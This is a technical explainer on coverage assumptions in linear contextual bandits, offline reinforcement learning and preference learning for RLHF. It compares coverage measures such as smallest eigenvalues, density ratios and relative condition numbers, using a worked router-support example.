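# Exploration and Coverage Assumptions in Linear Bandits and Preference Learning

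## The learning problem and why directions matter

In machine learning, a coverage assumption requires a learner's data to carry information about the quantities on which its later decisions depend. Such assumptions appear throughout the theory of bandits, which models repeated decisions under uncertainty, and in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. The two theories share much of their mathematics, and an example with two features illustrates most of what matters about coverage.

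A contextual bandit proceeds in rounds. In each round the learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a noisy reward for it, but does not observe what the other actions would have earned. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the training of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context and the response is the action, because each human ranking compared only responses to the current prompt.

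Suppose a customer asks a support assistant how to reset a router. Response A lists the steps, Response B only warns that a reset erases the saved settings, and Response C does both. The customer rates the response they receive, and that rating is the reward.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every context. Its value is the average reward it earns over the contexts that turn up. Regret is the reward a learner loses by comparison with always taking the best action:

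regret = sum over rounds t of [ maxₐ r(xₜ, a) − r(xₜ, aₜ) ],

where xₜ is the context in round t, aₜ the action taken and r(x, a) the expected reward. If C is worth 1.5 on average and the assistant sends A, worth 1, that round adds 0.5. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, attach a caveat: the formula takes the contexts as they come, so it means most when the learner's actions have little influence on later contexts. Separate prompts satisfy this better than the successive turns of one conversation do. With a fixed data set there are no rounds to add up, and Zhu and colleagues use the per-prompt version instead, the average gap in reward between the best policy and the learned one.

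### Estimating a linear reward

A learner could try to estimate the reward of every context and action separately. Its worst-case regret would then be of order √(nMk) for n rounds, M contexts and k actions, according to Lattimore and Szepesvári, who give 2¹⁰⁰ as an example of how large M can be. This approach does not work for free text because the same prompt almost never recurs.

The usual way out is the linear reward assumption. A known function φ turns each context and action into a feature vector, a list of d numbers, and the expected reward is the inner product

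r(x, a) = θ'φ(x, a),

where θ is an unknown parameter vector and the prime marks a transpose. For the router question, let the first feature be 1 if the response lists the steps and the second be 1 if it contains the warning. Then A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), with rewards θ₁, θ₂ and θ₁ + θ₂. Ratings of A and B now say something about C, even if nobody has ever sent C.

Reward models for language models have roughly this form. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common construction in which a small linear head on a language model turns the model's final hidden state into one score. The hidden state corresponds to φ and the head's weights to θ. The match is imperfect because Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed for their analysis but point out that InstructGPT's training could change φ as well.

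Given n observed feature vectors φ₁, …, φₙ and rewards r₁, …, rₙ, ridge regression picks the θ that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty λ‖θ‖². The solution is

θ̂ = (V + λI)⁻¹(φ₁r₁ + … + φₙrₙ), with V = φ₁φ₁' + … + φₙφₙ'.

The design matrix V is the sum of the outer products of the observed feature vectors, so it can be computed without the rewards. A learner can therefore work out how precise its estimate will be before seeing any ratings, as long as it knows which responses will be rated.

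How precise depends on the direction. Set λ = 0, let the noise η in each rating be independent with variance 1, and fix the responses in advance. Substituting rᵢ = φᵢ'θ + ηᵢ into the formula gives

θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹(φ₁η₁ + … + φₙηₙ).

Now take any vector z and look at the error in its predicted reward, z'(θ̂ − θ). This is a weighted sum of the noise terms, with weight z'V⁻¹φᵢ on ηᵢ. Variances of independent terms add, so the error has variance

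(z'V⁻¹φ₁)² + … + (z'V⁻¹φₙ)² = z'V⁻¹VV⁻¹z = z'V⁻¹z.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, √(z'V⁻¹z), which is the covariance-weighted norm of z. With Gaussian noise, the error is exactly Gaussian with variance z'V⁻¹z (Jamieson, *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits*). If the noise has standard deviation σ, the standard error is multiplied by σ.

Suppose the assistant's log contains 100 ratings of A and one of B. Then V is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, which gives the standard errors in the first column below. The other two columns show the standard errors after more data is added to the same log.

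| Direction z | 100 ratings of A, 1 of B | 900 more of A | 1 more of B instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the steps | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1), the warning | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1)/√2, both, at unit length | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Nine hundred extra ratings of A barely reduce the standard error in the mixed direction, while one extra rating of B cuts it by almost a third. Sample size is therefore a poor guide to how precise an estimate will be. In general, the standard error over all directions of unit length is largest in the least-explored direction, where it equals one over the square root of V's smallest eigenvalue.

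If the true parameter is θ = (1, 0.5), C is the best response. Since C − A = (0, 1), choosing between C and A depends on the sign of θ₂, and the 100 ratings of A provide no information about it. With Gaussian noise, the assistant's estimate of θ₂ is negative about 31% of the time, which leads it to choose A. The 900 extra ratings do not change this probability. Choosing between C and B is easy because C − B = (1, 0) lies in the direction the log covers well, and the gap is ten standard errors wide.

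### Confidence when the learner picks its own data

The derivation above fixed the responses in advance. A bandit learner picks each action in the light of earlier rewards, which ties the features to the noise, and *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) notes that the classical confidence region then ceases to be valid. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that survives this. It leads to the confidence ellipsoid, the set of parameters ϑ with

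(ϑ − θ̂)'(V + λI)(ϑ − θ̂) ≤ β.

For noise with tails no heavier than a standard Gaussian's and a true parameter no longer than m, Lattimore and Szepesvári give the radius as

√β = m√λ + √(2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det(V + λI)/λᵈ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains the true θ in all rounds simultaneously. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of V + λI, and each half-axis has length √(β/eigenvalue). In the router example, with λ close to zero, the ellipse is ten times as long in the warning direction as in the steps direction.

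By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in any predicted reward z'θ is then at most √β times the covariance-weighted norm of z, now computed with V + λI. The uncertainty has the same shape as before, but the multiplier is larger. The multiplier for a single direction fixed in advance does not depend on d, while the ellipsoid's grows roughly with √d because the ellipsoid has to cover every direction simultaneously.

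The penalty λ makes V + λI invertible even when the observed features don't span the space, but it adds no information about the directions they miss. If every observed feature vector is perpendicular to a unit vector u, the ridge estimate u'θ̂ is zero whatever the true parameter is, and the interval in that direction has half-width at least m, so the learner has learned nothing from the data about that direction beyond the bound it assumed at the start.

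A short calculation connects all this to regret. Let a* be the best action in some context and â the action with the highest estimated reward, which a greedy learner takes. Write z = φ(x, a*) − φ(x, â). The loss is z'θ. Since the estimate ranked â at least as high as a*, z'θ̂ is zero or negative, and so

loss = z'θ ≤ z'(θ − θ̂) ≤ √β · √(z'(V + λI)⁻¹z).

Only uncertainty along the difference between two candidate actions can lead the learner to choose the worse one, so the learner never needs to explore a direction along which all available actions have the same component.

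Direction also matters for bias in historical data. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, consider a learner that starts from historical logs whose parameter differs from the live one. Earlier work typically assumed a bound ρ on the overall size of that difference. Han and colleagues prove that, with only this bound, even a learner that knows the logs' parameter exactly faces worst-case regret of order min(ρT, √(dT)) over T rounds. The bound is too coarse because the same value of ρ is compatible with a problem where the logs already identify the best action and with another where they mislead the learner.

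### What comparisons can and cannot identify

Most human feedback on language models comes as comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to give calibrated scores. The standard model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x as

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

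Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response is preferred with probability 50% when the two rewards are equal, 62% when its reward is higher by 0.5, and 88% when it is higher by 2. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the parameter that makes the recorded choices most probable. With a linear reward, it minimises the sum of −ln σ(θ'(φ_w − φ_l)), where σ is the logistic function and φ_w and φ_l are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. This is logistic regression on reward differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it this way and treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process.

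Feature differences thus take the place that feature vectors had in the ratings problem. The design matrix becomes the sum of the outer products of φ_w − φ_l, and dividing by n gives the average Σ. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimate satisfies

√((θ̂ − θ)'Σ(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ (C/γ)·√((d + ln(1/δ))/n),

up to a regularisation term, with C a constant. This is an ellipsoid again, long wherever Σ is small. The number γ reflects how flat the logistic curve can get over the permitted rewards, and it shrinks exponentially as their range grows. The reason is that lopsided comparisons teach little: near a tie the curve has slope 0.25, while at a reward difference of 5 the slope is below 0.007, so a near-tie carries nearly forty times as much information about the same feature difference.

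Taking differences cancels any reward term c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this ambiguity is harmless for training. Two rewards that differ only by such a term produce the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy when the objective is reward minus a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the reference policy where training starts. However, comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, so learning it requires other data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses anchors, which concern the probability that a single response clears a fixed threshold.

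The cancellation also explains why work on preferences uses a centred covariance, which is computed after subtracting each prompt's mean feature vector. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses one, for example. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same policy, the average outer product of the difference between their feature vectors is exactly twice that policy's centred feature covariance.

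Some of what comparisons leave undetermined can change which response is best. If the data in the router question compare only A with B, the only feature difference is A − B = (1, −1), so the data determine only θ₁ − θ₂. Both θ = (1, 0.5) and θ = (0, −0.5) predict that people choose A over B 62% of the time, and no number of such comparisons can distinguish them. Yet C is the best response under the first parameter, where it beats A by 0.5, while A is best under the second, where C loses to it by 0.5.

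Unlike the prompt-only term, this ambiguity changes which response should win, because adding t to both coordinates of θ raises A and B by t but C by 2t. Σ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The difference C − A = (0, 1) has a component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, so its covariance-weighted norm is infinite without regularisation. A modest number of comparisons between C and A would supply the missing direction.

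Software will still return an answer. A vanishingly small ridge penalty picks the shortest parameter vector that fits the data, which with plentiful data is (0.25, −0.25), and this ranks A above C. Zhu and colleagues make θ identifiable by requiring its entries to sum to zero, which selects the same vector here. This constraint is harmless when every response has its own indicator feature, because it then only fixes the arbitrary level of the rewards. When responses share features, it becomes an assumption about the true θ, which is false in this example if the true θ is (1, 0.5).

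Data can also lack information about a direction that does not affect the choice between responses. Zhu and colleagues give the example of one prompt with two responses, (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the difference (0, 1) or its negative, so the data contain no information about the first feature, and the covariance-weighted norm of (1, 1) grows without limit as λ shrinks. But the data are adequate for choosing between the two responses because they have the same first feature, and subtracting (1, 0) as a baseline leaves (0, 1), whose norm is at most 1.

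When each response has its own indicator feature, identification depends on the graph whose edges join responses compared in the data. If the graph is connected, the rewards are determined up to a single constant. If it splits into two pieces, each piece has its own free constant, so responses in different pieces cannot be ranked against each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this point to reward models for text, where a comparison between two items is meaningful only if similar training comparisons connect the items or their features.

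None of this depends on people following the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption and show that the fit approaches the nearest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A pair that never appears has weight zero, so a reward model's prediction for it is extrapolated from features. In the linear case, the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix controls how large the extrapolation error can be.

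A linear reward model can be precise about many things and still have no basis for the comparison that decides which response to send. Which directions a good policy needs, and what ensures that the data contain them, depend first on who controls the data. A learner that chooses its own actions can seek out the missing directions, as optimistic algorithms do by favouring actions whose reward is still uncertain. If the data set is fixed, the learner can instead use pessimistic estimation, which lowers the estimated reward of responses about which the data provide little information.

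## Choosing a measure of coverage

Estimation error depends on direction, but a theorem usually summarizes that dependence in one number. This number, the coverage coefficient, measures how well a data distribution covers a policy or a set of policies. Researchers use several definitions, and the same data can have a coefficient of 2 under one and infinity under another.

The coefficients depend on the kind of data but not the amount. The design matrix V is n times the average outer product Σ, so for unit noise the variance z'V⁻¹z of a predicted reward equals z'Σ⁻¹z/n. The quantity z'Σ⁻¹z is the squared covariance-weighted norm per observation, or squared norm for short. Predicting the reward for a vector with a squared norm of 100 takes a hundred times as many observations as for one with a squared norm of 1, at the same precision.

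### The smallest eigenvalue

The bluntest requirement is a lower bound on λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Write z as a combination of Σ's orthonormal eigenvectors with coefficients c₁, …, c_d. Since Σ⁻¹ divides each component by the matching eigenvalue,

z'Σ⁻¹z = c₁²/λ₁ + … + c_d²/λ_d ≤ ‖z‖²/λ_min.

A lower bound on λ_min therefore limits the error of every prediction, whichever policy the learner later considers.

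In high dimensions this gets expensive. If features have length at most one, their average squared length is at most one as well. That average is the trace of Σ, which is also the sum of its d eigenvalues, so dλ_min ≤ 1 and

λ_min ≤ 1/d.

λ_min is at most 1/d, which is about 0.00024 for a reward model with 4,096 features. With unit noise, such a model needs at least 409,600 ratings to reach a standard error of 0.1 in the least-covered direction. A theorem that treats λ_min as a constant therefore hides at least one factor of d. Kim and colleagues, who study preference learning on a model's own outputs, mention the 1/d limit next to their assumption that a certain covariance has smallest eigenvalue at least λ. Their bound on the squared Euclidean error in θ after one round of training contains the factor d/λ, so this factor is at least of order d².

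Because λ_min does not depend on the target policy, it can also be far too pessimistic. In the router question, Response A is at (1, 0) and Response B is at (0, 1). If 99% of the ratings concern A and 1% concern B, then Σ = diag(0.99, 0.01) and λ_min = 0.01. The squared norm is 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 for a policy that always sends A and 1/0.01 = 100 for one that always sends B. The bound ‖z‖²/λ_min is 100 for both policies, which is exact for B but about a hundred times too large for A.

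λ_min also depends on the units of the features, which are arbitrary. If an engineer records the warning feature as 0.5 instead of 1 and doubles θ₂ to compensate, every predicted reward stays the same, as does B's squared norm of 100, but λ_min falls from 0.01 to 0.0025.

### Density ratios

Density ratios compare the probabilities of responses without using features. If a policy μ collected the data, the density ratio of a response a to a prompt x under another policy π is π(a|x)/μ(a|x). The single-policy ratio is the largest such value for one target policy, and the all-policy ratio is the largest for any policy the learner might output. Both definitions assume that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. Otherwise, the density ratio must also be multiplied by the ratio of the prompt's probability in use to its probability in training.

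The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has only a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) credits the concentrability coefficient to Munos (2005). Older guarantees for approximate dynamic programming depended on the largest estimation error over all states, which ordinary regression does not control. The new coefficient was roughly the largest density ratio between any policy's state distribution and that of the data. Guarantees could then use the average error multiplied by this coefficient. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) lists many later papers that assume the coefficient is finite, including Munos and Szepesvári (2008), and notes that this assumption often fails in practice.

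The multiplication works for any non-negative function f of prompts and responses. If every density ratio is at most C, then

average of f under π = average of (π/μ)·f under μ ≤ C · (average of f under μ).

If f is the squared prediction error, the mean squared error under the target is at most C times the mean squared error on the data. The argument does not use linearity, so the bound also holds for a reward model that fits badly.

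The all-policy ratio is usually enormous. If the learner might output any policy, the ratio equals one over the smallest probability in μ, so it is at least the number of possible responses. For ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, that number is 10⁴⁰. For problems with finitely many states and actions, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes a closely related requirement, that every state-action pair have probability at least d_m. The optimal sample size for accuracy ε over H steps is then of order H³/(d_mε²), up to logarithmic factors, so it grows without limit as d_m approaches zero.

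Restricting the set of policies can lower the density ratios. Kim and colleagues consider policies that reweight a reference policy by exp(θ'φ), with features of length at most one. If the parameters of two such policies are a distance r apart, their density ratios are at most e²ʳ. One factor of eʳ comes from the exponential weights and the other from the normalising constants. The bound is 7.4 at r = 1 and about 22,000 at r = 5.

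Linear features allow a weaker version of the all-policy requirement. Jamieson's *Linear Function Approximation* defines C_all as the largest average squared norm that any policy's feature vectors attain. For plain least squares over H steps, the loss is at most of order √(dH⁴C_all/n), provided that the linear class can represent each step's regression target. C_all is at least d, because the average squared norm under the data-collecting policy is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is d. Even with ideal data, the bound therefore has a factor of at least d in front of 1/√n.

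#### When one policy is enough

Whether a learner needs all-policy coverage depends on how it uses its estimates. Let a* be the best response, â the learner's choice, r the true reward and r̂ the estimate. Adding and subtracting terms gives

r(a*) − r(â) = [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)].

The first bracket is the error on the best response, which Jin and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty. For a greedy learner, the middle bracket is at most zero because â has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the overestimate of the response the learner chose. A poorly covered response can easily be chosen because its estimate came out high by chance, an effect Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. Limiting this effect by coverage alone requires data that cover every response the learner might choose.

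A pessimistic learner avoids this requirement. It subtracts from each estimate a penalty b(a) at least as large as the likely error, then picks the action with the highest result. The penalised estimate of â cannot exceed its true reward, so the last bracket is at most zero. The first is at most 2b(a*), so the bound depends only on the coverage of a*.

For example, suppose the log contains 99 ratings of A and one of B, the true rewards are 1 and 0.5, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the assistant can send only A or B. The single-policy ratio for always sending A is 1/0.99 = 1.01, close to the ideal value of 1. A greedy assistant still sends B about 31% of the time, because B's single rating is often higher than A's average. If the assistant first subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, it sends B about 1% of the time.

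Jin and colleagues extend this reasoning to problems with many steps. Their pessimistic algorithm requires the data to come from the environment in question but makes no assumption about coverage. Its loss depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy's trajectories, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in linear problems. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) credits them with first using pessimism to replace uniform coverage with coverage of the optimal policy. It also lists a 2021 paper by Rashidinejad and colleagues among those applying pessimism to problems with finitely many states and actions.

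The single-policy ratio predates these results. Agarwal and colleagues trace it to Conservative Policy Iteration, an algorithm Kakade and Langford published in 2002, and note that the ratio never exceeds the all-policy ratio. But a small single-policy ratio does not guarantee that every learning method will succeed. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* that several common preference-learning methods can fail even when the best action is sampled more than half the time.

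#### Long responses

Even the single-policy ratio becomes a problem for long responses. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its density ratio is the product of the token ratios. If the target policy gives each token of a 200-token response 1.1 times the probability that the data-collecting policy gives it, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

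Requiring coverage token by token would be more convenient but is not enough when people compare whole trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions), as Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) show in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They construct problems where the per-step ratio is C but the per-trajectory ratio is C^H, where H is the number of steps. They also prove that, with only a bound C on the per-step ratio, the worst-case expected loss stays at order min(C − 1, 1) however many comparisons the learner has, even when the reward is a sum of rewards for individual steps.

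The result is for the worst case over all such rewards, so a usable bound for long responses needs further structure in the reward, which the linear assumption provides.

### The relative condition number

Let Σ_target be the average outer product of the feature vectors under the target policy and Σ_data the same average under the data. The relative condition number is

κ = largest value of w'Σ_target w / w'Σ_data w over all non-zero vectors w.

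If w is a possible estimation error θ̂ − θ, then w'Σ_target w is the mean squared error of the predicted rewards under the target policy, and w'Σ_data w is the same error on the data. So κ is the largest factor by which a linear model's mean squared error can grow from the data to the target.

Two bounds follow at once. Taking f = (w'φ)² in the density-ratio inequality gives

w'Σ_target w ≤ C · w'Σ_data w,

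so κ is at most the largest density ratio. And if features have length at most B, the numerator in the definition of κ is at most B²‖w‖² while the denominator is at least λ_min‖w‖², so κ ≤ B²/λ_min.

The gap between κ and the density ratio can be infinite. Suppose half the ratings concern A and half concern B, which gives Σ_data = diag(½, ½). The target always sends a response that combines the two, with features (1, 1)/√2. Since the data never contain that response, its density ratio is infinite. For w = (w₁, w₂), though,

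w'Σ_target w / w'Σ_data w = ½(w₁ + w₂)² / ½(w₁² + w₂²),

and this is largest when w₁ = w₂, where it equals 2. The model can predict the unseen response's reward with only twice the mean squared error it has on the data, because ratings of A and B determine both coordinates of θ.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any closed and bounded set of feature vectors, there is a data distribution with κ ≤ d for every target policy. One can construct this distribution from the features alone, whereas collecting data with a small single-policy density ratio requires knowing the policy one hopes to find. By Cauchy–Schwarz, (w'φ)² ≤ (φ'Σ⁻¹φ)(w'Σw) for every w. If φ'Σ⁻¹φ is at most d for every feature vector φ, averaging over the target's responses gives κ ≤ d.

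The meaning of a finite κ assumption depends on which policy is in the numerator. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' results, the target policy determines only the states, and the actions are uniformly random. In a contextual bandit, the states are the prompts, which no policy influences, so this κ measures the coverage of random responses regardless of the target policy. Another of their results uses the target policy's own actions.

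The advantage over density ratios depends on the reward being linear. Agarwal and colleagues split the squared error into two parts. The estimation error ε_stat comes from limited data and shrinks as the sample grows, while the approximation error ε_approx is what even the best linear fit leaves over. Up to constants and factors for the horizon, their bound on the loss contains

√(κ·ε_stat + D·ε_approx),

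where D is the single-policy density ratio. The condition number can transfer an error of the form w'φ from the data to the target, but a departure from linearity does not have this form, so only the density ratio applies to it.

For example, suppose that in the router question, a response with both the steps and the warning confuses customers, which lowers its reward by 0.4. Ratings of A and B fit a linear model perfectly and are unaffected by this penalty. κ remains small, but the prediction for the combined response is still wrong by 0.4 after any number of ratings. Anyone checking the density ratio would have seen that it was infinite and that the prediction could be wrong.

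### The target's mean feature vector

If the claim concerns only a policy's average reward, a weaker condition suffices. Let m be the target policy's feature vector averaged over prompts and responses, and let ν be the same average for some baseline policy. The condition depends on the squared norm (m − ν)'Σ⁻¹(m − ν).

For any parameter error w, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|w'(m − ν)| ≤ √((m − ν)'Σ⁻¹(m − ν)) · √(w'Σw).

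The left side is the error in the target's estimated advantage over the baseline. The last factor is the error that the data keep small. This bound also gives a guarantee for pessimistic learning. Suppose the learner scores each policy by its lowest advantage over the baseline across all parameters in the confidence ellipsoid, then outputs the policy with the highest score. The output's true advantage is at least its score, which is at least the target's score. The output therefore falls short of the target by at most the largest error in the target's own estimated advantage.

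Zhan and colleagues use C_lin for the unsquared norm. They attribute to Zhu and colleagues a sample size proportional to C_lin²·d/ε² for accuracy ε, with a further factor for the flatness of the preference curve. Raising C_lin from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by 100.

This measure never exceeds κ when both use the same vectors. The squared norm of m is the largest value of (w'm)²/(w'Σw) over w. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, (w'm)² ≤ w'Σ_target w ≤ κ·w'Σw. The same argument holds when every vector is a difference between two responses' features.

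The two numbers differ when errors cancel across prompts. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the difference between the target's features and the baseline's is (0.6, 0.8) for one kind and (0.6, −0.8) for the other. With Σ = diag(0.99, 0.01), κ is 64, but the mean difference is (0.6, 0), whose squared norm is 0.36. The data therefore determine the target's average advantage precisely but provide little information about which kind of prompt it comes from. For someone who wants reliable rewards for individual responses, κ or a bound on each response's norm is the better measure.

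With ratings, ν can be zero. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, so Zhan and colleagues include a baseline. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same reason and adds that the baseline doesn't change the optimal policy, since it subtracts the same constant from every candidate.

The coefficient depends on the baseline, and it is zero when the baseline equals the target because m − ν is then zero. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting the baseline to the distribution that supplied one of the two responses in each comparison. Their guarantee then implies that the learned policy does at least as well as that distribution, provided the confidence set contains the true reward.

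### Centring for comparisons

Kim and colleagues build the cancellation into the covariance itself. Write S(π) for the centred feature covariance of a policy π. Their coefficient for a sampling policy π and a target policy π' (the mark here is part of the name and not a transpose) is

C(π→π') = smallest C such that w'S(π')w ≤ C · w'S(π)w for every w.

This is the relative condition number with centred covariances.

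The mean has to be subtracted separately for each prompt, because people compare responses to the same prompt. For example, a feature might equal 1 for every response to one prompt and −1 for every response to another, equally common prompt. Its overall mean is zero, so subtracting that mean leaves a variance of 1, which wrongly suggests that the data cover the feature well. The two responses in any comparison have the same value, so comparisons provide no information about the feature's weight. Subtracting each prompt's own mean correctly gives a variance of zero. The feature also drops out of the target's covariance, so it does not make C(π→π') infinite. Agarwal and colleagues obtain the same centred features from the gradient of the log-probability. For policies of the form exp(θ'φ), normalised for each prompt, this gradient is the feature vector minus its mean under the policy, because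 a term common to all responses does not change their probabilities.

The largest density ratio is still an upper bound on the centred coefficient C(π→π'). For any direction w and any prompt, the variance of w'φ under π' is at most its mean squared distance under π' from any other point, including its mean under π. That mean squared distance is at most the largest density ratio times the variance under π. Averaging over prompts gives the bound.

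Centring can change whether a data set appears to provide good coverage. With ratings split evenly between A and B, Σ is diag(½, ½) and κ for the combined response is 2. Suppose instead that a policy π samples A and B with equal probability and people compare the results. The mean feature vector is (½, ½), the centred vectors are (½, −½) and its negative, and S(π) has eigenvalues ½ and 0. The features don't vary in the direction (1, 1), so C(π→π') is infinite for a target π' that samples A half the time and Response C, with features (1, 1), the other half.

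A target that always sends C gives the opposite result. Its responses to a prompt do not vary, so S(π') and C(π→π') are both zero, even though comparisons of A with B cannot establish whether C is better than A. The coefficient measures how well the data support comparisons among the target's own responses. This suits Kim and colleagues' analysis, because their target optimises a KL-penalised objective and so keeps some probability on every response the reference policy can produce. They also assume that the target's centred covariance has no zero eigenvalue. A claim that a deterministic policy is better than some baseline requires the norm of m − ν, which is infinite here when the baseline is A.

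### Coefficients restricted to a reward class

Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, and a designer may also know more about a reward than that it is linear. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient for any class G of candidate rewards. For a candidate r, let

g(a, b) = [r*(a) − r*(b)] − [r(a) − r(b)],

where r* is the true reward. This is the candidate's error about the difference between two responses. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r in G, of

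(average of g over target–baseline pairs) / √(average of g² over the data's pairs),

or zero if that value is negative. It is large when some candidate agrees with the data and still misjudges the target. Their pessimistic learner's loss is at most proportional to this coefficient times √(log(N/δ)/n), where N measures the size of the class and n is the number of comparisons. Another factor grows as the preference curve flattens. For linear rewards log N is roughly d.

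The coefficient adapts to the class G. If G contains every function, the coefficient's square can equal the single-policy density ratio for whole trajectories, and with the recommended baseline the square never exceeds that ratio. For linear rewards, g is the inner product of θ* − θ with a feature difference, where θ* is the true parameter and θ is the candidate's. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the coefficient computed on the actual data is then at most C_lin. The coefficient scales like a norm, so its square is the quantity to compare with κ or a density ratio.

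Extra knowledge can make this coefficient much smaller than C_lin. Suppose people compare only A with B, and the question is whether to send C rather than A. The difference C − A = (0, 1) has an infinite norm, as before. But if the designer already knows that θ₁ = 1, every candidate error has the form (0, t). Such an error changes the predicted difference between A and B by −t and the predicted difference between C and A by t. The ratio is at most 1, so the coefficient is 1 and the comparisons suffice. The guarantee then depends on the designer being right about θ₁. Zhan and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that the true reward belongs to G.

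Other papers adapt the definition to their learners. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the worst candidate with an uncertainty function. Its measure is the average uncertainty about comparisons between the target's trajectories and those in the preference data, divided by the average uncertainty about pairs within the offline data. Kim and colleagues use mean absolute deviations instead of variances when a model learns from exact reward differences rather than noisy preferences, because this gives an error of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) considers learners that model the environment's rewards and dynamics. It extends a coefficient from Uehara and Sun that depends on the class of models, and introduces a Bayesian version that uses a posterior distribution over models.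 The Bayesian coefficient is never larger than the one it replaces, which is at most the density ratio if the class contains the true model.

### Which measure fits which claim

For a linear reward, the inequalities put most of the measures in one line:

(class-restricted coefficient)² ≤ squared norm of m − ν ≤ κ ≤ single-policy density ratio ≤ all-policy density ratio.

For comparisons, each of these quantities has to be defined for pairs of responses and their feature differences. A theorem that assumes a bound on a quantity further to the left applies to more data sets. The smallest eigenvalue has no fixed place in this ordering, although it bounds κ through B²/λ_min. If the data are split evenly between A and B, λ_min is ½, but the density ratio is infinite for a response the data never include. If every response is sampled often, the density ratios are finite, but λ_min is zero when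 the features of all the responses lie in a smaller subspace.

The right choice depends on what the coverage assumption has to support:

| Claim | Suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards are accurate in every feature direction | λ_min of Σ | At most 1/d for features of length one or less, and changes with their units |
| A greedy learner does well whichever policy it outputs | All-policy density ratio or, for linear problems, C_all | The ratio is at least the number of responses if any policy is possible; C_all is at least d |
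| Average error on the data carries over to one target, even if the reward is not linear | Single-policy density ratio | Infinite if the target uses a response the data omit, and can grow exponentially with length |
| A linear reward model stays accurate on average over the target's responses | Relative condition number κ | Does not control departures from linearity |
| The data determine a target's average advantage over a baseline | Norm of m − ν | Allows large errors on individual prompts |
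| Comparisons of one policy's responses are informative about those of another | Centred coefficient C(π→π') | Zero for a deterministic target, whether or not the data can rank it |
| A pessimistic learner matches a target when the reward belongs to a known class | Zhan and colleagues' coefficient | Depends on the true reward, which must belong to the class |

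## Finding the directions an active learner must explore

A learner that chooses its own actions can keep its regret low without any coverage assumption. The usual method is optimism, in which the learner takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound in every round. This works because each sample from a poorly covered direction improves coverage there, so the learner cannot keep sampling such directions for long.

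### The elliptical potential lemma

Let φ_t be the feature vector of the action taken in round t, and write

W_t = λI + φ₁φ₁' + … + φ_tφ_t'

for the regularised design matrix after t rounds. The quantity

s_t = φ_t'W_{t−1}⁻¹φ_t

is the squared covariance-weighted norm of φ_t just before its reward arrives. It is large when the learner is about to sample a direction it knows little about. If all features have length at most one, the elliptical potential lemma bounds the total:

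min(1, s₁) + … + min(1, s_n) ≤ 2 ln(det W_n / det W₀) ≤ 2d ln(1 + n/(dλ)).

With two features, λ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the right side is about 34, so s_t averages at most 0.0034. The lemma holds for every sequence of feature vectors, even one that an adversary picks.

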